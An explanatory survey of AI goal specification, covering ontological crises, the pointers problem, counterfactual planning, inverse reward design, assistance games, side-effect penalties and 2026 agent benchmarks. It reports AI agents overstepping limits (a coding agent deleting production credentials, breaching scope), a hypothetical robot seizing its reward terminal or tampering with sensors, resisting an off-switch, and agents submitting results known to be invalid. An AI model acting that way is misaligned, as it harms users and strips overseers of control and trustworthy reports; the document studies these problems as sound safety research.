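De Blanc (2011) named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He uses "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment, including the states and things that the model contains. The agent's utility function gives each state in the old model a number for how desirable it is. When the agent adopts a better model, the function may not be defined for the new states, in which case the agent can't plan until something translates the function to the new model.

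His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designer defined temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. A more accurate quantum model might not contain atoms at all, which would leave the agent's goal undefined.

A designer can avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, whose format stays the same when the agent's model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the numbers it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc thinks this is unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, the readings are only a proxy for that, and the agent may manipulate whatever produces them.

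He proposes translating the goal instead. A map φ takes each state s′ of the new model to a probability distribution over the states s of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to,

V(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) U(s),

where U is the original utility function. To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. He wants each model to be able to stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the old and new models' tables of transition probabilities for action x, and A₀ and A₁ their tables of the sensor readings expected in each state. The maps should then satisfy

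φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ, A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀.

He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and grows as q becomes a worse approximation of p. A program then adjusts both maps to make the total divergence as small as it can.

### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of his program. It gives values for his goal and for a second goal, standing in old cell 3, which he did not try.

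| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translated goal is to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The other goal, reaching old cell 3, is harder to translate. Suppose the designer chose that cell because it had a charging point. The map sends the agent to new cell 4, but the charger could just as well be in new cell 3. The agent's sensors can't tell the middle cells apart, and neither model includes chargers.

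Even the best map predicts movement poorly in the middle of the corridor. Stepping right from new cell 3 always takes the agent to cell 4, but translating into the old model and back gives cell 4 a probability of only 36 per cent and cell 5 about 50 per cent. This error does no harm here because the agent can plan with the new model and use the map only to assign values.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, assumes that the sensors and motors stay the same, and becomes impractical for large models. A domain with 20 true-or-false facts has about a million states, so each action's transition table would have about a trillion entries. He also requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. So if two boxes look and behave alike and the owner wants only one of them, the map may swap them.

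### Values in somebody else's model

De Blanc's designer can at least read the old model. When the goal is whatever a person wants, the old model is in that person's head. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, called the resulting difficulty the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) points out that people mostly care about things they infer rather than sense directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. These things are latent variables in a statistical model. People want the things themselves to go well, not just their estimates of them, and they can care about the happiness of someone they will never meet. But some of their latent variables may refer to nothing. If somebody wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a machine should do for that person.

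Wentworth asks which quantities in the world, or in the machine's model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Without an answer, the machine must either plan with the person's model and make that model's mistakes, or plan with its own, better model, in which the things the person values may not be defined.

Asking people doesn't avoid this problem. Wentworth imagines a system that shows somebody pictures of possible worlds to rank. In one, there is a genocide in a country that the pictures barely show, so the person ranks that world about as high as one without a genocide. The system may learn that people object to genocide only when it makes the news. If the system instead describes the actions it could take, the person has to predict their consequences and may not have the concepts to do so. Someone from before modern science could not usefully rank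 plans for genetic engineering.

Wentworth considers this the main conceptual obstacle to alignment. It is less serious when a goal refers to a door than when it refers to a ghost. He argues that concepts such as "tree" mark real patterns, because examining one tree tells you about others, and that an alien with a very different model could recognise the same pattern. A network that predicts a building well probably represents doors internally, but the designer still has to find that representation and attach the goal to it. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) argues that researchers have focused on aligning values and largely overlooked aligning world models in this way.

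### Byrnes and Holtman on hand-written parts

A designer might keep a few hand-written concepts inside a learned model and state the goal in terms of them. In 2021 Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that resembles the human brain, listed how to do this among the problems he hoped to solve. He expected future systems to learn their models from scratch by finding patterns in sensory data, and then patterns in those patterns. He wanted to give such a system a hand-written concept of a human that its goals could refer to, but did not know how to stop it from ignoring that concept and learning a separate one.

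Koen Holtman, a researcher in Eindhoven, replied that the difficulty came partly from fashion. He argued that machine learning theorists had come to distrust anything written by hand, while the people who build industrial robots and self-driving cars had never stopped writing parts by hand. He thought combining handwritten and learned parts was almost routine. An engineer can draw a network of nodes in which each node's probabilities depend on the nodes that point to it, then write some of those probabilities by hand and learn the rest from data.

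Holtman said that AI's pioneers were proud of robots with fully hand-written models. Byrnes asked whether the source code specified which doors were open, so that a robot would slam into one that was unexpectedly shut. Holtman answered that most of those robots could sense a little, and that their builders often hand-wrote the steps that turned sensor signals into facts, along with any necessary facts the sensors couldn't supply. This fairly describes Shakey, which could discover a shut door and plan a detour.

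Byrnes's main doubt was about scale. Even if programmers supplied five million labelled nodes, he wrote, the robot would have to add its own, such as one for a piece of Styrofoam stuck to its leg. These new nodes would have no labels and might overlap with the programmers' concepts. He worried that a robot might apply its hand-written concept of a human to teddy bears, and so trade people's welfare against that of toys. He also worried that it might understand people through its own nodes, as it might understand a complicated machine, and so leave them out of any goal that used the hand-written concept.

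Holtman said that Byrnes had misunderstood him as describing a giant network with a node for each concept. In Holtman's diagrams, a single node can stand for a huge part of the world, and the details are in a learned function that nobody needs to decode. The designer edits only the connections between a few large nodes.

The exchange ended without agreement, and Byrnes said he still had Holtman's work on his reading list. Holtman's answer deals with the objection about scale, because his diagram doesn't grow as the robot learns. But it doesn't provide what Byrnes was looking for, since a designer who can't see inside the large node still can't point to a human or a door within it.

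### Counterfactual planning

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes how a designer can use such a diagram to make a robot's program build a planning model that differs from the real world in a way the designer chose. The program works out the best action in that model, and the robot then takes the same action in the real world.

One of his designs lets people correct the robot's objective while it runs. They type a new reward function into a terminal, and the robot uses whichever function it received last. Imagine the planning model as a diagram with time running from left to right:

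- Nodes I₀, I₁, I₂ and so on stand for the signal from the terminal at each step, that is, the reward function then in force.
- Nodes X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on stand for everything else in the world. Arrows run to each one from the state and the action before it, and a learned function predicts it from them.
- Nodes A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on are the robot's actions.
- Diamonds R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards. Each has arrows from the state before and after the action, and from the terminal signal at that step.

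The danger comes from the arrows that run from later signals to later rewards. In Holtman's example, the robot can spend the next step either making ten paperclips or typing in a reward function that returns 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ whatever the robot does. Typing gives no reward during that step, but the huge reward follows one step later, so the planner chooses it. Even with a 1 per cent chance of success, fighting people for control of the terminal would have a higher expected reward than making paperclips.

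Holtman removes the incentive by redrawing those arrows so that every reward depends on I₀, the robot's current signal. Typing in a new function then has no effect on the rewards in the planner's calculation. Both options have the same value in the second step, and making paperclips is worth ten more in the first. People can still change the function in the real world, because the program builds a new planning model from the latest signal at every step.

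This change doesn't require anyone to understand the function that predicts X, but it makes the planner indifferent only to the signal. The terminal is part of X, and the robot might take it apart for scrap metal, so Holtman suggests keeping it far from the factory and supplying scrap closer by. In his earlier simulations, the simulated people in the planning model attacked the agent because their terminal did not work, which unexpectedly affected what the agent did outside the model. Holtman concludes that no technique can provably reduce such risks to zero.

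### Goals stated as sensor readings

The reward function still has to refer to something, so when X is nearly a black box, Holtman defines the reward in terms of readings from certain sensors. He requires the model to predict these readings correctly for every action, including actions the robot has not tried. For example, the owner could fit D1 with a sensor that detects damage. A goal defined this way still works however the model's concepts are regrouped, as long as the new model predicts the sensor's readings.

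De Blanc's objection applies to Holtman's paperclip robot, which could get more reward by altering the sensor that counts paperclips, or the computer memory that stores the count, than by making paperclips. Holtman would cap the reward for each step and surround the sensor and the computer with alarms. He sets the penalty for triggering an alarm at 200B, where B is the most the robot could gain in total by tampering. A plan with a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the alarms then has an expected penalty of 2B, twice the most it could gain.

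The calculation relies on the model to estimate the 99 per cent correctly. Sensors also have to exist before anyone can refer to them, and an owner can put one on a door but not on everything a robot might damage.

The designer could do more with a readable model, such as one Holtman considers that lists physical objects and their positions. The designer could penalise any plan in which an object enters a forbidden area, or edit the list before planning, for example by adding a barrier around the computer where the real building has none. Misleading sensor data could still put objects in the wrong places on the list.

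### Learned models that people can read

WorldCoder's Python programs partly achieve this. A person can read their variable names and use them to write a goal, but something else has to supply the list of objects.

*Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025) proposes a far more ambitious process, which would turn large amounts of data about the world into a single symbolic model that people could read. Reading it would be like studying a vast codebase and a textbook of new physics. The model would have no agent attached, and people would use it as a source of knowledge, for instance about how to make AI safe. If the process worked, the model would also give people terms for stating goals.

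The proposed method is compression. Suppose a building has 20 doors and a program needs 500 characters to describe how one behaves. Describing each door separately takes 10,000 characters. Defining "door" once and adding 30 characters for each door takes 1,100. A search for the shortest description would therefore tend to find general concepts. The agenda assumes that the world consists of parts that can be summarised this way. Its evidence is that people have little working memory, yet understand complicated things by breaking them into parts and learning each part separately.

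It addresses ontological crises by measuring the length of a program that describes the world, written in a language people already know, such as Python. If the best description needs unfamiliar concepts, the program has to define them, which makes it longer. A neural network would be a long definition because each weight adds to the total. The shortest way to define the new concepts in Python should therefore be a series of simple steps that a person could follow.

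This is the least certain part of the argument. The shortest program for a task is often hard to read, and some of that difficulty is expected under the agenda. Compression also favours concepts that save space, which may not be the ones people care about. If the records contain 10,000 trips through doors and one broken door, a program might store the breakage as an exception and have no general concept of an intact door.

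The agenda divides the work into three problems. The first is learning a concept from many examples, and the author describes the theory of this as well developed. The second is recognising a known concept in unfamiliar data, which is at an earlier stage and has no formal definition. The third is sorting raw data into sets of examples that share a structure, for which the author has only preliminary ideas. The author hopes to finish in three to five years but expects significant parts of the plan to prove wrong, and offered small payments to people who could find serious faults in it.

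### Checking a concept after an update

Until such models exist, a designer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a concept from a network's internal numbers. Suppose the probe classifies D1 as intact whenever one of those numbers is above 0.5. Intact doors score about 0.9 and broken ones about 0.1. The robot then updates its encoder to cope with dim lighting, and broken doors now score 0.6, so the probe classifies them as intact. The network's predictions may still have improved, because its other parts changed along with the encoder. The goal still includes the designer's condition, but the robot could now break D1 and still satisfy it.

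AdaJEPA suggests that this could happen in practice. While its plans improved, its decoded pictures often showed a red block as grey, so a goal that mentioned the block's colour could have gone wrong after such an update. This evidence is indirect because the experiment tested planning rather than the stability of concepts, and the decoder may have caused some of the errors. De Blanc tested his map only on two small hand-written models, which doesn't show how it would work on a trained network.

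AdaJEPA's own goals are less affected by this problem because they are pictures, which the robot can encode again after every update. But a picture of the box in room 1 also shows the lights and the furniture, and the robot can't tell from the picture which of these matter. A picture also can't show a condition such as "nobody has broken a door on the way".

Engineers can instead test the probe after each update on labelled photographs of intact and broken doors. With photographs, checking the owner's standard of 299 trials without a failure takes only seconds, so the robot could run the test itself and reject an update that fails. But the photographs show only the doors the building had at the time. If the managers later install glass doors, the probe may pass the test and still fail to recognise a broken glass door.

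## Can the system learn what its designer wants?

Photographs of broken doors can test a goal only if the designer thought to mention doors in it. In several proposals, the robot infers the objective from the reward the designer wrote, from how people behave, or from their answers to questions. The robot is then uncertain about what people want as well as about how the world works.

### The written reward as evidence

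*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that achieves this on her test maps, which contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, and may drive into it if it takes her reward literally. The paper proposes that the robot instead treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wants on the kind of map she had in mind.

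Describe a route by a list of counts φ, such as the number of dirt and grass cells it crosses, and a reward by a list of weights w, one per count. The route's value is then w · φ. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, and φ̃ the average counts of a robot that follows them on her test maps. The method assumes that she was more likely to write w̃ if the resulting behaviour was good by her true weights w*:

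P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃).

The number β stands for her skill at writing rewards. With β = 0 she picks one at random, and with a very large β she almost always picks the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a candidate w is the true reward,

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the robot's initial belief and Z(w) adds up exp(β w · φ) over the behaviour that every reward Alice could have written would produce. Dividing by Z(w) stops a candidate from gaining credit merely because it rates all behaviour highly.

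No test map has lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). The lava weight drops out of both, and the robot stays as unsure of it as it was at the start. Suppose each dirt cell costs a point, and the robot can either cross three dirt cells and two lava cells or go round over nine dirt cells. It considers three values for a lava cell, all equally likely:

| Value of a lava cell | Straight across | Round the lava |
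|---|---|---|
| −10 | −23 | −9 |
| 0 | −3 | −9 |
| 10 | 17 | −9 |
| Average | −3 | −9 |
| Worst case | −23 | −9 |

A planner that maximises the average reward would drive across the lava, because averaging over the candidate rewards gives the same plan as using their average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the route with the best worst case, which goes round the lava. But comparing worst cases requires a common reference point. Adding 100 to both routes in the first row would not change which route is better if lava is worth −10, but it would give crossing the better worst case. In their tests, measuring routes against average behaviour on the training maps worked best.

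The same caution can prevent some specification gaming. In another test, two sensors gave matching terrain readings on every training map, but on the new maps some cells registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The robot couldn't tell which sensor Alice had meant to rely on, so it went to a target that registered on both.

In a harder version, the robot described each cell by 50 numbers, none of which stood for lava, and it still mostly avoided lava. This partly eases the worry that a designer can't state goals in a learned model's terms. But the method did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three known terrains. It also assumes that the true reward is roughly a weighted sum of the numbers the robot has.

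The robot also avoids good things that Alice forgot to account for, such as a pot of gold. In a changing building, it would avoid new carpet, new doors and badge readers until someone told it what they were worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would solve this problem, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that idea.

### Learning from a person at work

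In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over it and learns more by watching the person.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a person should sometimes teach the robot what she wants rather than do the job as well as she can. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas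 if she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 points at first and gains her 4.1 later. A robot that expects her to maximise her immediate reward will misread that choice.

Finding the best strategies exactly is usually impractical because the robot has to plan for everything the person might want. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify a class of games in which one step is enough. Among actions that serve the task equally well, the person picks one that reveals the goal, and the robot interprets that choice as a sign of the goal. They tested this on a simple block-building task.

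Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied a much larger game, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in a world based on Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A standard model-free learner learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early attempts to place or break blocks were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the rewards and the player's actions, then plans with those predictions.

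A simulated player working alone completed 71 per cent of the house in 200 actions. With help from AssistanceZero, the player needed 158 actions, and together they completed 80 per cent. Real players also needed fewer actions, and they rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built walls too high, a player could break one block and it would remove the other extra blocks.

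This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals. But every goal was a house that the game could describe as a grid of blocks, so the assistant's model could already represent everything a player might want. A robot's learned model may be unable to represent some of what its user wants.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose assistance games as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a chatbot's responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. People can rate an unhelpful answer highly if it fools them, so this training can encourage deception. It also gives a chatbot little reason to ask what the user meant.

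### Why an uncertain robot accepts correction

The robot that can save two steps by ramming D1 might be unsure whether its owner wants the door kept. Say it thinks there is a 98 per cent chance that she is about to tear the door out and would gain 2 points, and a 2 per cent chance that she would lose 48. Ramming the door would then gain her 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 48 = 1 point on average. If the robot first lets her veto the plan, and this loses no points, the average gain is 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 points, because she stops the robot whenever she would lose.

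If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, the gain from asking is 1.96 − 2.92e. Asking is still better than ramming the door at once if she is wrong less than about a third of the time. But if the robot were certain that she would gain, it would calculate no benefit from asking, and even a small chance of a wrong answer would make asking a loss by its estimate.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses the same incentive for a robot that a person may want to switch off, and finds that making the robot more uncertain than necessary has drawbacks. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants, though uncertainty does not guarantee this.

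### When the designer is wrong about the robot

A designer can also write a reward that is right for the world as she imagines it but wrong for the real one. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has mixed them up. Rewards in their formalism belong to actions, and the robot can't act after pressing a switch, so she can only reward pressing one switch or the other. Any reward that looks right to her will therefore lead the robot to the unsafe state.

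Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that looking for one true reward, as inverse reward design does, can't work in general. Their example depends on what can be rewarded, since rewarding the safe end state itself would lead a well-informed robot to press the correct switch. But it shows that a designer who knows what she wants can still specify the wrong objective because of what she believes about the robot.

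Their method starts from a description of those beliefs. The robot works out which plans the designer would have expected from her reward. States that none of these plans visit might be forbidden, and states that all of them visit might be required. The robot then uses its own, more accurate model to look for a plan that avoids every state that might be forbidden and visits every state that might be required. If there isn't one, it asks about the states that cause the conflict.

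Suppose the owner never mentioned broken doors because she thought the robot was too weak to break one. None of the plans she expected would leave D1 broken, so the robot treats breaking it as possibly forbidden and fetches the key. If the key is missing, it asks whether it may break the door.

In simulated grids of 121 cells, the robot asked an average of 2 to 14 questions, depending on the type of task. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated an average of about one to six of the designer's expectations across all the grids. This comparison is weak evidence against the original method, because the simplified version left out that method's main inference step and could not ask questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan also gave the robot a correct description of the designer's beliefs, and a program that knew the right answers replied to its questions.

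### Penalising side effects

A designer can instead keep the written reward, R, and subtract a penalty for changing the world. The robot then maximises R − λd, where d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline and λ sets the size of the penalty. In work first published in 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind examined how the choice of baseline and measure can go wrong.

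If the baseline is the starting state, the robot is penalized for changes that other people make. If someone turned on the corridor lights during the errand, the robot could improve its score by turning them off. The baseline can instead be what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This avoids the problem with the lights, but the delivery now counts as a change because the box would still be in room 2 without the robot. Once the robot has its reward for the delivery, it can reduce the penalty by taking the box back. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but it also removes any reason for the robot to shut a door it has left open.

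The measure d can also cause problems. If it counts changed facts, using the key can score worse than ramming the door. Counting the states that the robot can no longer reach fixes this, because the robot can hang the key up again but can't mend the door. But this count would also penalise shredding old papers that the owner wanted destroyed. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed measuring how much an action changes the robot's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Their measure counts gains in ability as well as losses, so picking up a badge that opens many doors could carry a large penalty.

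The designer still has to choose λ. Ramming D1 saves 2 points, so any penalty above 2 makes the robot fetch the key. If the key is lost and ramming is the only way in, a penalty above 94 makes the robot give up, although the owner would accept a broken door to get the box.

The system can also ask users which changes they mind, but this can require too much computation. Mechergui and Sreedharan ran an earlier method of this kind on their grids, without specifying which changes were acceptable, and it solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

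### Preferences and mistakes

A robot that learns from people's behaviour has to separate what they want from the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a robot can't do this from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p that turns the reward into behaviour, π = p(R). The planner includes the person's skills, habits and errors.

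Suppose the owner always uses the key and never rams D1. She may want the door intact and choose well, want it broken and always choose the worst action for that purpose, or not care and follow a routine. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation can't distinguish them. More generally, any reward can explain her behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

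Choosing the simplest explanation may not reveal what the owner wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Two minus signs are enough to turn a sensible owner into a perverse one with the opposite wishes, so the programs are about equally long. The routine may need an even shorter program, because a realistic account has to describe both her wishes and her biases. This part of the argument is partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language.

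The robot can't choose a policy that is safe whatever its designer wants. For every policy, there is some reward function under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

The robot can still learn from people, but it needs an assumption about them that it can't get from their behaviour. It could learn from the owner's shouting only because its designer had assumed that people shout when something they value breaks. If the designer had assumed the reverse, the same shout would have misled the robot. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share assumptions of this kind.

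### A wrong model of the person

The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). This allows for occasional slips but not regular ones. Suppose the owner wants D1 shut at night but keeps forgetting. With β = 1 and the position she prefers worth 1 point more than the other, each night she leaves it open multiplies the robot's odds that she wants it open by e, or about 2.7. After ten such nights, those odds are about 22,000 times higher, even though she wants it shut.

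The value of β also matters. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues found that their robot learned best when it expected a moderately rational teacher. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many rewards for which the same route is best.

A designer who could not write down everything she wants now has to write down a model of how her wishes affect her behaviour, and this model can also be wrong. A robot can detect some errors in it by comparing its predictions with what she does. But it can't detect the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the wrong explanation predicts her behaviour just as well as the right one.

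Asking people directly avoids some of this guesswork, but it takes up their time, and answers slow down when many machines ask at once, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco. People also may not know the answer, so *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies which missing details affect an agent's success in software tasks and which questions a user can answer.

### Do language models already know what people mean?

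A designer might not need to teach a robot that owners dislike broken doors if a language model can already predict this. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that GPT-4 had weakened some researchers' old concern that it would be very hard to specify a function that judges outcomes roughly as people do. GPT-4 could already make many such judgements sensibly.

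Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier warnings Barnett had discussed, replied that he had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want. He thought the hard part was getting it to act on that understanding. Rob Bensinger had made the same point in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. Barnett accepted the distinction but maintained that specifying human values had turned out easier than expected.

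Barnett's point is useful in practice because a designer can ask a language model whether the owner would object to a plan, which is much easier than listing every object that might break. But the language model is also learned, so a planner can exploit its errors.

### How current agents handle unclear instructions

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when instructions are ambiguous or incomplete. They ran five language models on 48 computer tasks, each with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and context). The table gives average results for some of the conditions.

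| Instructions | Completed the task | Followed the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero is partly due to the scoring, which held agents to rules nobody had given them. The results for ambiguous rules are more informative. In one scheduling task, the instructions forbade using clearly secret material but described tools for reading protected profiles as resources for the job.

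Agents rarely asked about unclear rules. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answering the agents' questions would have helped by substituting results from runs with complete instructions. The success rate would have risen by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only about 3 when the rules were ambiguous or missing. An agent has a less obvious reason to ask about rules than about a missing goal, because it can finish the job without knowing what is allowed.

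In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handle ordinary requests that they could complete without overstepping. When a user asked for a directory to be tidied, Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 deleted every file, including the only copy of some production credentials. In a small set of paired tests, the same agent and model overstepped in 3.9 per cent of runs with a statement of what the user had authorised, and in 15.8 per cent without it. With another model, GLM-4.6, the share rose from 0 to 17.1 per cent when the statement was removed. But the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points in a broader set of scenarios that also varied other features, so the larger figures probably describe unusually sensitive cases.

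The software around the model made a larger difference. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate of unauthorised actions was 27.7 per cent in Claude Code and 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. A designer can therefore prevent many of these actions without changing the model, though the software will interrupt the user more often.

More capable models may also respect stated limits better. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) contains 30 security-testing tasks that an agent can complete only by going beyond its permitted scope. Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 35.6 points higher on staying within scope. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is evidence that greater capability does not always make agents more willing to break rules.

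These tests only partly settle the dispute about language models. An agent that deletes a credentials file may have misunderstood the user, or it may have known that the user would object. Qu and colleagues scored the agents' actions, which don't show which explanation is right. The shortcuts planted in BAITBENCH provide better evidence, because agents often submitted results they had already recognised as invalid.
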